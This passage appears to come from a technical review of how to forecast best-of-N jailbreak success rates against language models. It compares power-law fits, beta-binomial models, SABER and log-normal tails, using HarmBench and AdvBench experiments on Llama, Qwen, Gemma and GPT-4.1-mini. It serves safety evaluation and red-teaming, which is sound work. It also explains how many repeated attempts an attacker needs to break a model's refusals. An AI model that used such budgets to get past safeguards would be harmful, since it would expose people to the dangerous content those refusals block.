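When Biroli fitted the formula from Hughes and colleagues to budgets of up to 100 attempts, it gave exponents between 0.13 and 0.28. The line therefore predicted too many unbroken requests at large budgets. Hughes and colleagues found an error in the same direction on their more vulnerable models.

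Biroli then forecast the unbroken share at budgets between 100 and 10,000 attempts for two Qwen models, each with three ways of labelling successes. The power law was typically wrong by a factor of 1.4 to 2.6 in five of the six cases and by a factor of about 20 in the sixth. Biroli's own model, which assumes a particular spread of θ between requests, was typically within a factor of about 1.2. These tests used small models and mostly an attack that adds random noise to the model's internal representation of the request, so the exponents may behave differently for text attacks on larger systems.

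Mathematically, the line also can't continue forever on a fixed test set. As Biroli explains, the hardest request eventually accounts for nearly all of the unbroken share, which then falls exponentially, faster than any power law. If some requests have a θ of exactly zero, the share instead levels off above zero, while the fitted line continues towards an ASR of 100%.

Even if the curve does become a power law at large N, its early points may follow a different one. Kazdan and colleagues describe an unbroken share made of two terms, a large one that fades quickly and a small one that fades slowly. Suppose, for example, that it is

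0.9N^(−0.6) + 0.1N^(−0.1)

At one attempt, the fast term makes up 90% of the total. By 100 attempts it is already slightly smaller than the slow term, and by 10,000 it makes up only about 8%. The next table compares the true share with a line through the values at one and ten attempts. (The line is on the unbroken share because ASR is zero at one attempt in this example, so −log(ASR) doesn't exist there.)

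| Attempts | True unbroken share | Line through N = 1 and N = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 30.6% | 30.6% |
| 100 | 12.0% | 9.3% |
| 1,000 | 6.4% | 2.9% |
| 10,000 | 4.3% | 0.9% |

At 10,000 attempts, the line predicts about a fifth of the true number of unbroken requests. Fitting the line to later points reduces the error. A line through 10 and 100 attempts predicts 1.8%, and one through 100 and 1,000 predicts 3.5%. Leaving out early points, as Hughes and colleagues did, is therefore sensible, but a tester with a small sample may not have enough later points to fit.

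The line overestimates ASR in this example, but the lines in the experiments by Hughes and colleagues and by Biroli usually underestimated it, so two fading terms can't explain those errors. A straight line can overestimate or underestimate ASR, depending on which way the true curve bends beyond the sample.

Kazdan and colleagues also found that regression forecast real data badly, but their test may not have used the formula above. The regression they print sets −log(ASR) equal to a log N + c, without a second logarithm on the left. This makes ASR a power of N, with no upper limit. They report that some regression forecasts exceeded 100% and had to be capped. The formula from Hughes and colleagues can't produce such a forecast, because exp(−aN^(−b)) is always below 1 when a is positive. The poor results are therefore weak evidence against that formula, though the four objections still apply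 to it.

Kazdan and colleagues also used smaller samples, mostly budgets averaging between one and 100 attempts per problem, compared with the 1,000 that Hughes and colleagues used. They acknowledge that fitting a power law might work better with more data. They recommend modelling the spread of θ directly with a beta-binomial distribution, and Feng and colleagues found that a forecast from such a model was more accurate than the fitted line.

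## Extrapolating from how vulnerability varies between requests

The variation in θ between requests determines the shape of the curve, so a tester can estimate that variation from the attempts already made and use it to calculate ASR@N at any budget. A straight-line fit on log axes does not account for this variation.

### How a power law arises from exponential curves

If each attempt succeeds with probability θ, the chance that a request is still unbroken after N attempts is (1 − θ)^N, which falls exponentially. For θ = 0.01, going from 1,000 to 2,000 attempts divides this chance by about 23,000. The average over a test set often falls much more slowly, roughly as a power law. With an exponent of 0.4, the same doubling reduces the unbroken share by only about a quarter. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* explains how both can be true.

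After N attempts, nearly all requests with θ well above 1/N have been jailbroken, and nearly all with θ well below 1/N have not. The unbroken share is therefore close to the share of requests with θ below about 1/N. Suppose that each time the threshold for θ drops tenfold, such as from 0.01 to 0.001, 40% as many requests fall below it. Then each tenfold increase in N leaves about 40% as many requests unbroken. Because this ratio is constant, the unbroken share follows a power law, with an exponent of about 0.4. Each request's chance of remaining unbroken still falls exponentially with N, but the requests that are first broken at larger budgets tend to have lower θ.

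The paper proves a precise version. Suppose that the probability density of θ is close to Cθ^(b−1) when θ is near zero, where C and b are positive constants. For large N, (1 − θ)^N is close to e^(−Nθ), so the unbroken share is approximately the integral of Cθ^(b−1)e^(−Nθ). Substituting u = Nθ takes a factor of N^(−b) outside the integral and leaves

unbroken share ≈ C Γ(b) N^(−b)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers between the integers, with Γ(m) = (m − 1)! for any positive whole number m. The paper also proves the converse, that under mild conditions the density near zero must have this form if the curve is a power law with exponent b at large N.

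The curve changes with the shape of the left tail. If θ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the unbroken share is exactly 1/(N + 1), a power law with exponent 1 at large N. If no request has a θ below some minimum, the average eventually falls exponentially too. The researchers use this to explain why Llama 3 8B, one of the models in the *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* data, didn't follow a power law. Attacks on it succeeded on every request within the budget, so its distribution of θ had no heavy left tail.

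The researchers also plotted a separate curve for each of 159 jailbreak requests and 128 maths problems, and these fell exponentially as expected. The plots are weak evidence of independence between attempts, because the formula from Chen and colleagues calculates each curve from the number of successes and ignores their order. Hughes and colleagues also collected the jailbreak data in batches of 60 attempts and stopped at the first success, a limitation the paper acknowledges in an appendix, but neither problem affects the theorem.

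The theorem gives no reason to expect a suitable left tail in a new test set. The researchers suggest that benchmark designers deliberately choose problems with a range of difficulty, and that tidy curves attract more attention from other researchers. If so, the exponent depends on the choice of requests as well as the model and the attack.

### Fitting a distribution to the counts

To forecast from a small sample, a tester needs a formula for the spread of θ with few parameters to estimate. Kazdan and colleagues and Feng and colleagues both use the beta distribution, which has the density

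θ^(α−1) (1 − θ)^(β−1) / B(α, β)

Here α and β are positive numbers, and B(α, β) = Γ(α)Γ(β)/Γ(α + β) makes the total probability equal to one. The average θ is α/(α + β). Near zero, the density is proportional to θ^(α−1), so α corresponds to b in the theorem. When α is below 1, the density rises without limit as θ approaches zero, and the test set contains many very hard requests. If α = 0.4 and β = 4, for example, the average θ is 9%, but about 30% of requests have a θ below 1%, 12% are below 0.1% and 5% are below 0.01%.

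For a known θ, the chance of k successes in n attempts is C(n, k) θ^k (1 − θ)^(n−k). Since the tester doesn't know θ, the model averages this chance over the beta distribution. Multiplying the two expressions adds their exponents, and the integral is another beta function:

Pr(k successes in n attempts) = C(n, k) × B(k + α, n − k + β) / B(α, β)

This is the beta-binomial distribution. To fit it, a computer searches for the α and β that make the observed counts most probable. It does this by maximizing the log-likelihood, which is the sum over all requests of

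log B(kᵢ + α, nᵢ − kᵢ + β) − log B(α, β)

The term C(n, k) drops out because it doesn't depend on α or β. The number of attempts, nᵢ, can differ between requests.

The plug-in estimator sets θ to zero for any request with no successes. When a request fails all 100 attempts, this model instead uses the probability of 100 failures, averaged over every possible θ. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, it predicts that about 60% of the requests still unbroken after 100 attempts will be broken by the thousandth, while the plug-in estimator predicts that none will.

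The prediction assumes that the beta distribution still fits at values of θ too small for the sample to show. In *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, Singh and Singh (2026) prove that counts from n attempts generally can't determine the success rate for more than n attempts without such an assumption. On maths and code data, they found that beta-binomial forecasts overstated the remaining failures in three cases and understated them more than 85-fold in a fourth.

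Fitting a beta distribution to each request's observed success rate, k/n, is simpler than using the count likelihood, but these rates vary more than the true θ values do. If every request had a θ of 10% and the tester made ten attempts on each, most observed rates would lie between 0% and 30%. A fit to the rates would treat this scatter as real variation between requests. It would also give three successes in ten attempts the same weight as 30 in 100. The count likelihood accounts for chance in each count and gives the longer run more weight.

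Rates of zero cause a more basic problem, because the log of the beta density contains log θ, which is infinite at zero. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* avoided this by sorting the rates into bins and fitting the number of requests in each bin. Kazdan and colleagues tried the binned method on simulated problems with θ spread evenly between 0 and 1, and it put too much weight near zero. On real data, it consistently underestimated success at large budgets.

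### From the fitted distribution to ASR@N

A request is unbroken at budget N if it has no successes in N attempts. Setting k to zero and n to N in the beta-binomial formula therefore gives

ASR@N = 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N)/Γ(α + β + N)]

The unbroken share in this formula is also a product of N simple fractions:

β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + N − 1)/(α + β + N − 1)

Each fraction is the chance that one more attempt fails on a request that has resisted every attempt so far. After j failures, the average θ of the remaining requests is α/(α + β + j). With α = 0.4 and β = 4, this average is 9.1% at the start, 0.38% after 100 failures and 0.04% after 1,000. It falls because the easier requests tend to be jailbroken first, not because any request becomes harder.

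When N is large, Γ(β + N)/Γ(α + β + N) is close to N^(−α), which leaves a power law:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] N^(−α)

*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives the same tail in its analysis of how models improve with repeated sampling. In the example, Γ(4.4)/Γ(4) is about 1.69, and the two formulas give these results:

| Attempts per request | Exact ASR@N | Power-law approximation |
|---|---|---|
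| 1 | 9.1% | below zero |
| 10 | 40.7% | 32.7% |
| 100 | 73.6% | 73.2% |
| 1,000 | 89.4% | 89.3% |
| 10,000 | 95.8% | 95.8% |

The approximation is nearly exact for 1,000 attempts but useless for one. Feng and colleagues show that replacing N with N + β + (α − 1)/2 removes most of the error at small budgets. In the example, the corrected formula gives 40.7% at ten attempts.

The exact curve also helps explain why fitted lines can give wrong predictions. The unbroken share falls with an effective exponent of 0.19 between one and ten attempts, 0.35 between ten and 100, and 0.39 between 100 and 1,000. A line fitted to the unbroken share at small budgets would therefore be too flat and would underestimate ASR at large ones. The curve is much straighter in terms of −log(ASR), the quantity Hughes and colleagues used, with a slope that stays between 0.41 and 0.47.

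### SABER

Feng and colleagues call their forecasting method SABER, for Scaling-Aware Best-of-N Estimation of Risk. One version, SABER-Plugin, puts the fitted α and β into the power-law approximation. (Despite its name, it is different from the plug-in estimator.) The version they use for most of their results, SABER-Anchored, starts from the measured success rate at n attempts:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

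If ASR@100 is 73% and the fitted α is 0.4, 27% of requests remain unbroken after 100 attempts. Multiplying the budget by ten multiplies this share by 10^(−0.4), or about 0.398, so the forecast ASR@1000 is 89.3%. The formula doesn't use β, and starting from the measured ASR@100 corrects for some of the mismatch between the beta distribution and the real spread of θ.

Anchoring works best when every request has had the same number of attempts. When the number varied at random between requests, SABER-Plugin was 0.8 percentage points more accurate than SABER-Anchored at forecasting from an average of 50 attempts to 200. SABER-Anchored was still slightly better at larger budgets.

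Feng and colleagues calculate a margin of error by first estimating the standard error of α from how sharply the likelihood peaks. They then put the two ends of the 95% interval for α into the anchored formula. If the standard error in the example is 0.05, the interval runs from about 0.30 to 0.50, and the forecast for 1,000 attempts runs from 86.5% to 91.4%.

This interval is too narrow if the requests are a sample from a larger population, because it treats the measured ASR@n as exact. With 159 requests, a measured rate of 73% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the anchored formula passes on 40% of that error, or 1.4 points. The interval includes only the error in α, which contributes about 1.3 points, so it omits an error of about the same size. It also assumes that the beta distribution is correct.

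The same formula can be turned around to estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a target rate τ:

N = n × [(1 − ASR@n)/(1 − τ)]^(1/α)

In Feng and colleagues' formula, the unbroken share shrinks as N^(−α), so a small α means that risk grows slowly and that reaching a high success rate takes a very large budget. They write the opposite, that a small α means rapid growth and that a modest budget is enough. Every row of the table starts from an ASR@100 of 73%.

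| α | ASR@1,000 | ASR@10,000 | Attempts per request to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 83.0% | 89.3% | about 460,000 |
| 0.4 | 89.3% | 95.7% | about 6,800 |
| 0.8 | 95.7% | 99.3% | about 820 |

Their results match the formula. For one combination of attack, model and grader, with a fitted α of 0.81, ASR reached 95% after 484 attempts. For another, with a fitted α of 0.16, ASR was only 75% after 1,000 attempts, and reaching 95% would take roughly 20 million attempts if the same power law continued.

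Because the exponent is 1/α, a small error in α has a large effect on the estimated budget. In the example with α = 0.4, the interval from 0.30 to 0.50 gives a budget between about 3,000 and 27,000 attempts. Feng and colleagues report three estimates of the budget for 95%, each made from 200 attempts per request. The estimates were 466, 382 and 197, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. These are good results, but all three true numbers were within 2.5 times the original 200 attempts, so they don't show how accurate the method would be at 100 times that number.

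Feng and colleagues have released a software package that takes the number of successes and attempts for each request and returns the forecast, its interval and the budget needed for a target rate.

### How accurate SABER's forecasts were

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on the same 159 HarmBench requests that Hughes and colleagues used. They ran all 12 combinations of three attacks, two target models and two graders. One attack made random variations of the text. The other two, ADV-LLM and Jailbreak-R1, used language models trained to write or rewrite the prompts. The targets were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. One grader was a classifier trained for HarmBench, and the other was GPT-4.1-mini following written instructions.

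For each combination, they made 10,000 attempts per request and used the full record to calculate ASR@1,000. They then drew 100 of the attempts on each request at random, made a forecast from those alone and repeated this five times. SABER-Anchored was wrong by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the plug-in estimator. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25 for SABER, but the 12 errors in the results table average 1.66.)

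The improvement varied widely between combinations:

| Attack | Model | Grader | Measured ASR@1,000 | Plug-in estimate | SABER forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text variations | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4.1-mini | 88.0% | 65.4% | 88.9% |
| Text variations | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 88.6% | 67.0% | 82.5% |
| ADV-LLM | GPT-4.1-mini | HarmBench | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
| ADV-LLM | Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 100% | 100% | 100% |

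SABER improved the forecast most in the first row, reducing an error of more than 22 points to less than one. No improvement was possible in the last row, because the attack had already succeeded on every request within 100 attempts. SABER's worst result was in the second row, where its forecast was six points too low. SABER greatly reduces the usual underestimate but does not remove it, since its forecast was still too low in nine of the 12 combinations.

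SABER also stayed fairly accurate with less data. Cutting the number of requests from 159 to 80 raised its average error from 1.7 to 2.1 points, and cutting it to 40 raised the error to 2.9. With about 800 attempts in total, the average error was 3.0 points for ten attempts on each of 80 requests, 3.4 for five on each of 159, and 3.5 for 20 on each of 40. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts and no limit on the number of requests, the estimate of α was most precise with about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests.

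These tests show that SABER can forecast over a tenfold increase in budget. They don't cover the jump from 100 attempts to 10,000 or 100,000, where the forecast depends more heavily on the assumed left tail.

The measured rates in these tests also come entirely from automated graders. SABER therefore forecasts the share of requests on which the grader will flag at least one response, whether or not that response is a real success. When the text variations were used against Llama-3.1-8B, ASR@1,000 was 97.6% according to the HarmBench classifier and 88.0% according to GPT-4.1-mini. SABER forecast 96.4% and 88.9%, respectively. Each forecast was within 1.2 points of the rate measured with the same grader, although the two graders' rates differed by almost ten points.

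### Spending attempts on the hardest requests

Kazdan and colleagues published their beta-binomial estimator a few months before SABER. It fits α and β to the counts in the same way and uses the exact formula for ASR@N. They also changed how the tester collects the data. Instead of making the same number of attempts on every request, the tester follows these steps:

1. Find the requests with the fewest successes so far.
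2. Among those, choose the one with the fewest attempts, breaking ties at random.
3. Make one attempt on it and record the result.
4. Repeat until the total number of attempts runs out, then fit the beta-binomial model to all the counts.

At first, no request has a success, so the tester cycles through the whole list. Once a request has a success, the tester stops attempting it until every other request has a success too. An easy request may get only one or two attempts, while the remaining attempts go to the requests that keep failing.

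The reason is that at large budgets, it makes almost no difference whether an easy request has a θ of 0.25 or 0.75, since an attack will succeed on it either way. Kazdan and colleagues support this with a calculation for the plug-in estimator. If a tester somehow knew every θ, the variance of the estimate would be lowest when the number of attempts on each request was proportional to

√[θ(1 − θ)^(2N−1)]

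For a budget of 1,000, a request with θ = 0.0005 should get the most attempts, and one with θ = 1% should get only about one three-thousandth as many. A request with θ = 0 should get none, but a tester can't distinguish it from a very hard one, so the practical rule keeps giving attempts to both.

The calculation is only a partial justification, because it assumes many attempts on each request and minimizes variance, while the plug-in estimator's main problem with small samples is bias. Kazdan and colleagues conjecture that the beta-binomial fit benefits similarly, but they don't prove it.

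Choosing the next request based on past results doesn't change which values of α and β make the data most probable. The choice depends only on results the tester has already seen, so its probability doesn't involve α or β. The same is true of the decision to stop at the first success. Stopping this way biases the simple estimate 1/T, but a success on attempt T still enters the likelihood as one success in T attempts. In both cases, the attempts must be independent, with a fixed θ for each request.

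Kazdan and colleagues tested the full method on maths, coding and jailbreak data, using three to six models for each. They forecast success within ten to 1,000 attempts and compared these forecasts with rates calculated from 10,000 attempts per problem. Their forecasts were closer to the measured rates than forecasts from regression or the binned fit were, and for some models the mean squared error was more than ten times lower. The maths and coding results are more reliable than the jailbreak results, because the jailbreak data came from the stopped runs in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*.

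The comparison also changed two things at once. The beta-binomial forecasts used the new allocation rule, while the competing methods used equal numbers of attempts. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit of the rule alone is "difficult to empirically isolate" on their datasets, so they turned to simulations. In one, they spread θ evenly between 0 and 1 across 64 problems and forecast success within 1,000 attempts from only 256 attempts in total. Taking the square root of their mean squared errors gives these typical errors in percentage points:

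| Method | Equal attempts per problem | More attempts on hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Binned fit to rates | 17.4 | 5.1 |
| Beta-binomial fit to counts | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Most of the improvement came from fitting the counts. The conditions also favored the beta-binomial model, because a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 is a beta distribution with α and β both equal to 1.

The rule helped more clearly in a simulation where half the problems had a θ of 0.3 and the rest were impossible. With equal numbers of attempts, the fit did not distinguish impossible problems from hard ones and overestimated success. Concentrating attempts on the unsolved half reduced that error much faster. But when most problems were hard, the rule made little or no difference, because nearly all the problems stayed in the group with the fewest successes and received similar numbers of attempts. A tester is likely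 to face the same situation with a model that refuses almost every request.

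## Checking a forecast and seeing when it fails

A tester can check a forecasting model by fitting it to some of the attempts and seeing how well it predicts the rest. Poor predictions are a good reason to reject the model, but accurate ones are weaker evidence in its favor, because at budgets larger than any yet tested, the forecast depends on requests that have never been jailbroken.

### Holding back attempts

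Suppose a tester has made 1,000 attempts on each request and wants to forecast ASR@10,000. The check has five steps:

1. Fit the model to the first 100 attempts on each request.
2. Compare the fitted curve with the measured one at budgets up to 100.
3. Forecast ASR@1,000 and compare it with the share of requests broken within all 1,000 attempts.
4. Repeat with at least one model that has a different left tail.
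5. Refit to all 1,000 attempts, forecast ASR@10,000, and continue a random sample of the unbroken requests to 10,000 attempts.

The check and the real forecast both cover a tenfold increase in attempts, but they depend on different requests. The rise in ASR between 100 and 1,000 attempts comes mostly from requests with θ between about 0.001 and 0.01. The rise between 1,000 and 10,000 comes mostly from requests with θ between 0.0001 and 0.001, and the check provides little information about them.

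Feng and colleagues used a random 100 attempts, but the first 100 are equivalent if the attempts are independent. Using the first 100 can also reveal a change over time, such as an update to a hosted model halfway through the test. It works for runs that stopped at the first success too, because cutting each record off at attempt 100 leaves exactly what a shorter run would have produced. The tester should not reshuffle the attempts first, because that would move later successes into the part used for fitting.

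Biroli fitted his model to one set of runs and tested it on a separate set of 10,000 attempts per request. The two sets gave similar estimates of how hard each request was, with correlations of 0.85 for one target model and 0.96 for the other.

Checking a forecast over a short range takes relatively few attempts. For one combination of attack, model and grader, Feng and colleagues used ten attempts per request to forecast an ASR@50 of 93.1%, and the measured rate was 93.3%. For another, they forecast 98.2% and measured 96.4%. Forecasts are generally more accurate when they are based on more attempts. When Feng and colleagues forecast ASR@1,000, their average error was 2.3 percentage points with 50 attempts per request and 1.3 points with 200.

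A forecast that is accurate on held-back attempts may still fail on other requests. Feng and colleagues warn that the fitted α and β may change with the test set. To test forecasts on new requests, Biroli repeatedly split 400 requests at random into two halves, fitted his model to one half and forecast the results for the other. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the forecast of the unbroken share at budgets above 100 attempts was typically wrong by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3, depending on the grader. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with the more lenient grader, it was wrong by a factor of about 3, because one or two requests determined the end of the curve in each half.

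### Comparing left tails

Two statistical models can fit the same attempts about equally well and still give different forecasts. Biroli compared the beta distribution with a log-normal one, in which the logarithm of θ follows a bell curve. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with IBM's Granite Guardian as the grader, the log-normal fit had a median θ of about 1.2%, and each standard deviation multiplied or divided θ by about six. Under that fit, roughly one request in 40 would have a θ below 0.04%.

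The beta and log-normal distributions differ most near zero. In the left tail of a beta distribution, the share of requests below θ falls by the same factor with each tenfold drop in θ. In a log-normal distribution, that factor keeps growing, so there are fewer extremely hard requests, and the unbroken share falls more and more steeply on log axes as attempts increase.

The table shows the typical factor by which each forecast of the unbroken share was wrong at budgets between 100 and 10,000 attempts. The "both" rows count a response as a success only if both graders flagged it.

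| Model | Grader | Log-normal | Beta | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Granite | 1.22 | 1.64 | about 20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 1.04 | 1.55 | 2.62 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Both | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1.72 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Granite | 1.23 | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HarmBench | 1.07 | 1.72 | 1.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Both | 1.05 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

The log-normal model was the most accurate in every row, and on the 7B model the beta distribution did no better overall than a fitted line. But the log-normal fit used far more data than a tester trying to save money would collect. Biroli collected 300 responses to each of 100 variations of every request, or 30,000 responses per request, three times as many as in the run he was forecasting. The comparison is therefore good evidence about the shape of the left tail in these experiments, but it doesn't show how well a log-normal model would do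 with 100 responses per request.

Some of the errors also matter less than they seem to. On the 3B model with the Granite grader, the beta and log-normal forecasts were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. They diverged only after the unbroken share had fallen below 0.1%, or less than half a request in a set of 400. An error that small would not show in an ASR rounded to the nearest percentage point, but it could greatly change an estimate of how many attempts it takes to break every request.

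Biroli ran the same check on another test set, fitting the models to 50 variations of each of 200 HarmBench requests and forecasting the results of 1,950 new attempts. With Granite as the grader, the log-normal forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.3, the beta forecast by 1.5 and the fitted line by 6. Under two stricter ways of labelling successes, 86 and 135 of the requests, respectively, never succeeded. Every forecast was then within a factor of 1.1 of the actual result, so a tester who had used only those labels would have had no reason to prefer one model to another.

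The fit must include the unbroken requests, even though they have no measurable θ. Biroli tried leaving out requests with fewer than three successes. When both graders had to agree, leaving them out raised the typical error from a factor of 1.05 to about 1.5 on the 3B model and 1.7 on the 7B model. Excluding these requests removes much of the left tail, so the model looks easier to jailbreak than it is.

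### Requests that may never break

No choice of model can make up for the lack of information about very small values of θ. If one request has a θ of zero and another has a θ of one in a million, 100 attempts on each will almost certainly all fail. Over a million attempts, however, the second request has a 63% chance of breaking, while the first never breaks.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* describes this as a problem of resolution. After n attempts, the tester knows roughly how many requests have a θ below 1/n but not where they lie between zero and 1/n. The fitted distribution puts the right number of requests in that range, and its formula determines how they are spread within it.

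An invented example shows how much can depend on that choice. In one model, 159 requests follow the beta distribution from the earlier examples, with α = 0.4 and β = 4. In the other, 10% of requests are unbreakable and the rest follow a beta distribution with α = 0.546 and β = 4.86. The first five rows of the table give the average number of requests with each result after 100 attempts.

| | No unbreakable requests | 10% unbreakable |
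|---|---|---|
| No successes | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| 1 success | 16.3 | 13.7 |
| 2 or 3 successes | 19.7 | 18.5 |
| 4 to 10 successes | 34.5 | 36.1 |
| More than 10 successes | 46.6 | 48.6 |
| ASR@1,000 | 89.4% | 85.2% |
| ASR@10,000 | 95.8% | 88.6% |
| ASR@1,000,000 | 99.3% | 89.9% |

The two models' counts differ by at most 2.6 requests, and chance alone would typically move the count at that point by almost four. If the data came from the model without unbreakable requests, its log-likelihood would on average exceed the other model's by less than one. Statisticians usually want a difference of about two before they accept an extra parameter. Yet at 10,000 attempts, one model predicts about seven unbroken requests and the other about 18.

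More attempts on the requests that remain unbroken can show which model fits better. Under both models, 42 of the 159 requests remain unbroken after 100 attempts each. By 10,000 attempts, about 84% of those 42 would have broken under the model with no unbreakable requests, compared with 57% under the other. If the tester chose 20 of the 42 at random and continued each to 10,000 attempts, about 17 would break under the first model and 11 under the second. This would take at most 198,000 further attempts, about an eighth of the 1.59 million in a full run on all 159 requests.

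The follow-up also gives an estimate of ASR@10,000 that needs no assumption about the left tail. Suppose 15 of the 20 break. The estimated unbroken share is then 42/159 × 5/20, or 6.6%, so the estimated ASR@10,000 is 93.4%. Testing only 20 of the 42 adds a standard error of about 1.9 points. The sample has to be random, because choosing the requests that look easiest would make the estimate too high. The result applies only up to 10,000 attempts, because the five unbroken requests could be unbreakable or just harder to break.

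### A model that missed its own data

Adding a group of unbreakable requests to a beta model doesn't guarantee a good fit. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 100 attempts on each of 100 requests against three open models with an added defense. Many requests never broke, so they fitted a beta distribution plus a share of requests with θ exactly zero.

| Model | Measured ASR@100 | Fitted ASR@100 | Forecast ASR@1,000 |
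|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.0% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.0% | 18.9% | 21.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 15.0% | 9.3% | 14.4% |

Zhang and colleagues forecast the success rate at 1,000 attempts, and every forecast was lower than the rate they had already measured at 100. That can't be right, because further attempts can't undo a success. They saw that the forecasting model did not fit the data they had fitted it to, and they drew no conclusion about budgets above 100.

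They blame the shape of the distribution, saying that some requests broke on nearly every attempt, a long tail of others broke only rarely, and no single beta distribution could represent both groups. This may partly explain the result for Llama, but it can't explain the result for Gemma. The attack on Gemma produced only 22 successes across 15 requests, so no request can have broken more than eight times in 100 attempts.

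The fitting method may better explain the failure. Zhang and colleagues used the method of moments, which chooses parameters to match summary figures such as the average and variance. The requests that break most often strongly influence those figures, so a fit can match the figures and still get the number of unbroken requests wrong. Feng and colleagues instead maximized the likelihood of the counts, which gives direct weight to every request without a success. The failure is therefore weak evidence against beta models in general.

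Gemma's ASR@100 was 8% instead of 15% when Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with a different random seed and on different hardware. About one attempt in 450 succeeded, so the number of broken requests depends heavily on how a few successes are distributed across requests. For this reason alone, a forecast can miss a single measured rate by several percentage points.

SABER-Anchored, the version of the forecast that starts from the measured ASR@n, always matches the data at n attempts, whatever the fitted distribution. A tester who uses it could therefore easily overlook a bad fit. The tester should also calculate ASR from α and β alone and compare it with the measured curve at several budgets up to n.

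### Does the curve become exponential?

A forecast can also fail because the unbroken share starts to fall faster than any power law, as happened with Llama 3 8B. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* attributes this to the lack of a heavy left tail.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, propose a more general rule, in which strong attacks change the form of the curve. They tested instruction-tuned Llama and OLMo models on AdvBench (a public set of harmful requests) and other test sets. They sampled each model repeatedly on the plain requests and on requests with added text generated by two automated attack methods. Mistral-7B, another open model, graded the responses.

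Without the added text, the unbroken share fell roughly as a power law. With it, the share fell faster, and they fitted a formula with an extra exponential term:

unbroken share ≈ C N^(−ν) e^(−μN)

Here C, ν and μ are constants. The exponential term has little effect when N is well below 1/μ and dominates when N is well above it. The change depended on the model as well as the attack. Under attack, the curve for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct bent sharply, while the curve for a stronger model, which Halder and colleagues call GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to a power law.

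They derive the formula by supposing that θ has a minimum, θ_min, across all possible requests. The chance that an attempt fails can then be written as

1 − θ = (1 − θ_min)(1 − ε)

where ε is zero for the hardest requests and larger for easier ones. After N attempts, every request shares the factor (1 − θ_min)^N. This is the exponential term, with μ = −log(1 − θ_min), which is close to θ_min when θ_min is small. The average of (1 − ε)^N supplies the power law, by the same calculation as for a beta distribution, if ε has a power-law tail near zero. If θ_min is zero, the exponential term disappears.

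Halder and colleagues also offer a theory of why an attack would create such a minimum. In a simplified model where each response is a string of binary choices, the possible responses form clusters, some of them unsafe. A weak attack slightly raises the probability of the unsafe clusters and leaves some requests almost perfectly safe, while a strong attack gives every request some minimum chance of an unsafe response. The theory explains how a minimum could arise, but experiments must determine whether real models have one.

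Biroli disputes the interpretation of those experiments. The unbroken share of a fixed test set is an average of exponentials, so it must eventually decay exponentially, once the hardest request dominates the average. For K breakable requests, the share is then close to (1 − θ_min)^N / K, where θ_min is the smallest θ in the set. This exponential decay must occur even if the requests come from a population whose curve follows a power law indefinitely. It is also a special case of the formula from Halder and colleagues, with ν = 0, C = 1/K and μ determined by the hardest request.

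The bend comes at about 1/θ_min attempts. For a beta distribution, the share of requests with a θ below some small value t is approximately

t^α / [α B(α, β)]

Setting this equal to 1/K gives a typical value for the smallest of K requests. With 159 requests and β = 4, the results are:

| α | Typical smallest θ | Budget where the curve bends |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 × 10^(−12) | about 600 billion |
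| 0.4 | 6 × 10^(−7) | about 1.6 million |
| 0.8 | 4 × 10^(−4) | about 2,400 |

With α = 0.4, the power law also predicts about one unbroken request at a million attempts, so too few requests remain for the results to keep following the smooth curve. Where the bend appears depends on which requests happen to be drawn. In 80% of test sets drawn from this distribution, the smallest θ would be between about 2 × 10^(−9) and 5 × 10^(−6), which puts the bend anywhere from 200,000 to more than 400 million attempts. Doubling the number of requests multiplies the typical budget at which the bend appears by 2^(1/α), or about 5.7 when α is 0.4.

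A tester forecasting ASR@10,000 can therefore usually ignore the bend if α is 0.4, but not if it is 0.8. This also weakens the explanation for Llama 3 8B. If its θ values came from a beta distribution with α = 0.8, an attack would typically break all 159 requests well within 10,000 attempts, even though that distribution has exactly the power-law tail the model supposedly lacks. The 159 requests included no extremely hard ones, but a larger set might have.

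The same effect could produce the pattern that Halder and colleagues found. If a stronger attack raises the smallest θ in a test set from one in 100,000 to one in 100, the bend moves from about 100,000 attempts to about 100. The tester would see a power law under the weak attack and an exponential curve under the strong one, although both curves must eventually become exponential. The curve would also bend earlier for a less resistant model.

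To test his explanation, Biroli ran 10,000 attempts on each of 400 AdvBench requests. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with the Granite grader, attempts at the hardest request succeeded about once in 111 tries. The measured curve followed his log-normal model up to about that budget and then diverged from it. The curve's local exponent, which would be constant in a power law, rose from about 2 to about 100. When he drew random subsets of the requests, the curves for larger subsets diverged at larger budgets, as the finite-set explanation predicts. If all requests shared a minimum θ, the point of divergence would eventually have stopped moving as the subsets grew.

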